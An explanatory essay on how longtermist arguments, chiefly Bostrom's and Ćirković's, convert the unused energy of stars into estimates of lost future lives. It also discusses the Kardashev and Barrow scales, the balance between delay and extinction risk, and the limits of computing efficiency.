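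## How do longtermist arguments use the gap between present and possible energy use?

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which rates 2.06 on the decimal scale and is roughly 2 × 10^13 times the power humanity uses. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many lives may lie in it. Some longtermist arguments turn the unused power of the stars into a number of lives, in four steps:

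1. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts.
2. The Sun supplies 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the stars of the galaxies around the Milky Way together supply something like 10^39.
3. A person, or a computer simulation of a person's mind, needs a certain number of watts, so each of these supplies could support a certain number of lives.
4. If humanity never uses the power, those lives never happen, and the world loses whatever value they would have had.

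The argument can be made without the Kardashev scale. Its best-known version, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), uses only stars, computing power and lives. A year earlier, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, Ćirković had called his estimate a natural extension of the idea of a Type II civilization. He also added a "Type IV" civilization, which uses the energy of a supercluster of galaxies. Using all the light of a supercluster as bright as 10^12 Suns would rate only about 3.3 on Sagan's scale.

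### From watts to lives

Bostrom, a philosopher, starts from the Virgo Supercluster, which contains the Milky Way and about 10^13 stars. He assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The number of minds that could run at once is then

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 potential lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

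The figure of 10^42 operations per second depends on how much power is available. It comes from Robert Bradbury, who, as Gurses explains, assumed a supply of 10^26 watts and an energy use of 10^-16 joules per operation. At that efficiency, a simulated mind runs on 10 watts, about half of what a human brain uses.

Ćirković started from the physical minimum energy for processing one bit of information, which is lower at lower temperatures. He took a century of the supercluster's starlight, assumed that a tenth of it went into computing at 2.73 kelvin (the temperature of the radiation that fills space), and got 5 × 10^69 bits. Allowing 10^23 bits per human, he concluded that a century's delay means losing about 5 × 10^46 lives, which is 500 million times Bostrom's figure.

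Bostrom thought this estimate too generous because no known technology could come close to using all that energy, but most of the difference between the two totals seems to come from a mix-up of units. Ćirković took the 10^23 bits from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who measured life by the rate at which it produces entropy. A person who gives off 200 watts at 300 kelvin produces about 7 × 10^22 bits every second, so Dyson's number describes roughly one second of a life. Dividing by the 3.2 × 10^9 seconds in a century reduces Ćirković's total to 1.6 × 10^37 lives, about a sixth of Bostrom's.

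The table converts these assumptions into watts per person and applies them to the Sun.

| Assumption | Watts per person | People the Sun could support at once |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use in 2025 | 2,400 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Ćirković's estimate, corrected to lifetimes | 26 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Bostrom's simulated minds | 10 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Bostrom's biological humans | 3.8 × 10^16 | 10^10 |

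The last row is Bostrom's cautious alternative for readers who doubt that computers could host people. It assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star, and still gives more than 10^13 lives lost per second across the supercluster. This estimate depends very little on energy, because each person around a star like the Sun would have nearly four times the power of a Type I civilization.

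All these figures describe what would be physically possible. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) allows for the chances of failure and estimates an expected total of about 10^30 lives, mostly digital, or about 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about expansion into space. At the rate Bostrom estimates for the supercluster, there would be 10^30 lives in about half a minute.

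### Why the argument needs watts

A Type I civilization would use less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's power. If the number of lives is proportional to power, it would also support less than a ten-billionth of the lives that the Sun's full output could. The decimal scale makes this gap look smaller because it is logarithmic. Moving from humanity's current 0.73 to Type I at 1.00 covers a fifth of the distance to the Sun's full output at 2.06.

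The difference matters for expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose humanity could choose between certainly reaching Type I and a gamble with a 1% chance of using all the Sun's output and a 99% chance of staying where it is. The gamble has an average rating of 0.74, so the certain option looks better at 1.00. Measured in watts, the gamble averages 3.8 × 10^24, or 380 million times as much as Type I. Averaging the ratings gives the wrong answer because they are logarithmic, which shrinks the large outcomes before they are averaged.

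Extinction causes a second problem. A civilization that uses no power has no rating, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as power approaches zero. Any chance of extinction would therefore make the average rating minus infinity, and every risky plan would look equally bad. Averaging watts avoids this problem because extinction counts as zero.

### Delay and extinction

Bostrom argues that humanity should not simply develop technology as fast as possible, even if every second of delay means 10^29 fewer lives, because extinction would be a far greater loss than delay. Later writers have blurred the distinction between the two losses. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on an effective altruism wiki, notes that people who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the loss from never expanding, although his title refers to the loss from expanding late. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes"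 for the former.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a helpful picture. He draws humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time, so that the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. In the simplest case the curve is flat, and a future of T years has an area proportional to T. Raising the chance of getting that future by a fraction p is worth p × T years of it. A delay of d years costs d years of it. The two balance when

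d = p × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and the reduction in risk, p, is one percentage point, the delay it would justify, d, is 10 million years, which is the figure Bostrom gives.

The same formula also applies to a century's delay in reaching Type I. If every later stage also slips by a century, humanity loses 100 years out of a billion, or one part in ten million. Slowing down would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.00001 percentage points. If only Type I came late and later expansion kept to schedule, the loss would be even smaller, because the Sun gives off as much energy in a twelfth of a second as a Type I civilization uses in a century.

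Ćirković thought that excessive caution about settling space could itself waste much of humanity's potential. He imagined a civilization that is in no hurry to travel through space because it believes it has unlimited time. It abandons this attitude at once when it discovers that the expansion of its universe is accelerating and will put distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an expanded version of the paper, Ćirković adds a risk term to the calculation and argues that civilizations confined to a small region are more likely to die out.

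That argument can reverse the advice without changing Bostrom's arithmetic. If an extra century on one planet carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss from the added risk would be ten times the loss from the delay. Bostrom's inference is therefore little help in choosing how fast to grow without an estimate of how the speed of growth affects risk.

### The scale as a goal

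Others treat using more energy as closer to an aim in itself. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that emerged in 2022, calls for faster technological growth and speaks of climbing the Kardashev scale. Its founders, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argue from thermodynamics that life tends to capture and use more and more free energy, and that civilization should follow this tendency. But a tendency in nature isn't a reason to think its result is good, and a civilization can climb the scale by wasting energy. The movement has a better case when it argues that growth brings more and better lives, or that stagnation is dangerous. Here it shares Bostrom's concerns but disagrees with him about the risks.

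The scale has also entered government documents. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites to serve as AI data centres. The application called them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In February, a public notice from the FCC (2026) repeated the phrase and explained the scale in a footnote citing Kardashev. The agency approved the satellites on 25 November. *« Civilisation de Kardachev de type II »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the FCC itself said the project promised to bring humanity closer to Type II.

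The approval sets a slower pace than that language suggests. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), SpaceX must begin deployment by November 2033 and have a tenth of the satellites in orbit by 2035 and half by November 2038. The company may not have to launch them all. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) mentions concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and interference with astronomy.

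At a generous one megawatt each, a million satellites would supply 1 TW. That would raise humanity's rating by 0.002, and the Sun's output is 380 trillion times larger than what the satellites would supply. They could matter a great deal for AI, but they would cover a negligible share of the distance to Type II.

### Efficiency and Barrow's scale

The number of lives that a given amount of power can support depends on how efficiently machines and bodies use it, so better machines can take the place of more power. El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the TOP500 ranking through 2025, performs 1.81 × 10^18 calculations a second on 29.7 megawatts. At that efficiency, a mind of 10^17 operations a second would need about 1.6 megawatts, and all the power humanity uses would run 12 million such minds. At Bradbury's efficiency, the same power would run two trillion. Going from El Capitan's efficiency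 to Bradbury's would increase the number of minds 160,000-fold, whereas reaching Type I would increase the available power 500-fold.

Ćirković later came to doubt the scale for this kind of reason. He and Bradbury considered how much computing a civilization can get from its energy and concluded, in a paper Gurses quotes, that Kardashev's classification needs to be abandoned or significantly modified.

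The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that runs inward. It ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate:

- Type I-minus works with objects of its own size.
- Types II-minus to IV-minus control genes, molecules and atoms.
- Types V-minus and VI-minus control atomic nuclei and elementary particles.
- Type Omega-minus controls the structure of space and time.

Barrow focused on control at small scales because large-scale engineering takes enormous amounts of energy. Humanity's place on his scale depends on what counts as control. Ćirković put humanity at about Type II-minus, while Gurses puts it as high as Type VI-minus because physicists can set the spin of a single electron in the laboratory.

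Gurses's paper, which appeared in September 2026, combines the two scales by asking how many operations a civilization could perform per second. An operation here means setting one two-way feature of matter, such as a bit in a chip, to a chosen value. The combined index is Ξ = K + B, where K is the Kardashev rating and B measures efficiency:

B = log10(E₀ / E) / 10

E is the energy per operation, and E₀ is 2.61 × 10^-23 joules, the least energy needed to erase a bit at the temperature of the radiation that fills space. Humanity scores 0.73 for power and −0.78 for the efficiency of its computer chips, so its combined index is −0.05. If humanity used all its power to run chips, they could perform about 10^28 operations a second.

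The index shows how much recent progress the Kardashev rating misses. The energy used per logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950, while humanity's power use has only quadrupled since 1965. The index also shows that efficiency cannot replace power indefinitely. Chips that release their heat at room temperature could become roughly 600,000 times more efficient before reaching the physical minimum, which smaller components would not lower. Using the Sun's full output would increase humanity's power by a factor of 2 × 10^13. The exception to the efficiency limit is reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and has no fixed minimum energy use per step.

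The number of computing operations does not measure welfare. A simulated person and a spam filter may use the same number, and the combined index would not distinguish the two. Longtermists need a separate assumption that the future minds would be conscious and would have lives worth living. Bostrom calls the second part a weak assumption, since people commonly think that even present lives are worthwhile and an advanced civilization could probably arrange better ones. It is harder to establish that the minds would be conscious, and his estimate of 10^38 depends on it.

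### Does value grow in proportion to resources?

A person with ten times as much money is rarely ten times as happy. Bostrom illustrates this with Bill Gates, whose well-being does not seem dramatically higher than that of many people with far less money. If each tenfold increase in power similarly added the same amount to the value of the whole future, the Kardashev rating would be the right measure of that value. Moving from today's level to Type I would then achieve a fifth of the possible gain from using the Sun's full output.

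In the longtermist argument, however, extra resources mostly support extra people, and one person's happiness need not count for less because others are happy too. Bostrom accepts that some goods, such as diversity, may grow more slowly than population, but he replies that it is enough for a significant part of what matters to keep growing in proportion to population. Even if that part made up only a millionth of all value today, multiplying it by 2 × 10^13 would make it 20 million times as large as all value today.

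The arithmetic in this reply is strong, but the conclusion depends heavily on a component of value that may be tiny or may not exist. People who distrust such conclusions have reason to distrust this one, whatever they think about energy.

### The chance of using the energy

However much sunlight there is in space, humanity may never collect it. Travel between the stars may prove impractical, or civilization may end first. But even a very small chance of success can have a large expected value. A one in 20 trillion chance of using the Sun's full output equals, in expected watts, all the power humanity uses today, although nobody knows how to estimate probabilities that small.

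The argument would still have some force if humanity's Kardashev rating never rose. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* notes that humanity would have another 200,000 years if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With today's population and 80-year lives, those periods would hold 2 × 10^13 and 10^17 future lives, respectively.

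A more serious difficulty is how long humanity can expect to survive. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk of extinction stayed that high in every century, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add only about six years to that, compared with Bostrom's 10 million. Humanity could expect to last a billion years only if the risk fell to about one in ten million per century.

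Longtermists can reply that the present danger may be temporary. Ćirković thinks that risk falls as a civilization spreads, because settlements around many stars would be hard to destroy all at once. The argument for astronomical value therefore depends on a prediction about future safety as much as on the supply of energy.

### Lives that never begin

On some ethical views, only people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so it is no loss if 10^38 possible people are never born. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would shorten about six billion lives by an average of 40 years, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease.

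He adds that energy might matter even here. If researchers learned to stop ageing, some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from the resources of space, and he thinks it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. They could gain immensely if more resources kept improving their lives, but only a little if the benefits levelled off, as the benefits of wealth do now.

The balance between speed and safety depends on whose lives count. If Type I and everything after it arrive a century late, someone who counts all possible future lives equally loses a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the same delay could remove nearly all the benefit, because almost all of them would die before Type I arrived unless a cure for ageing came first.
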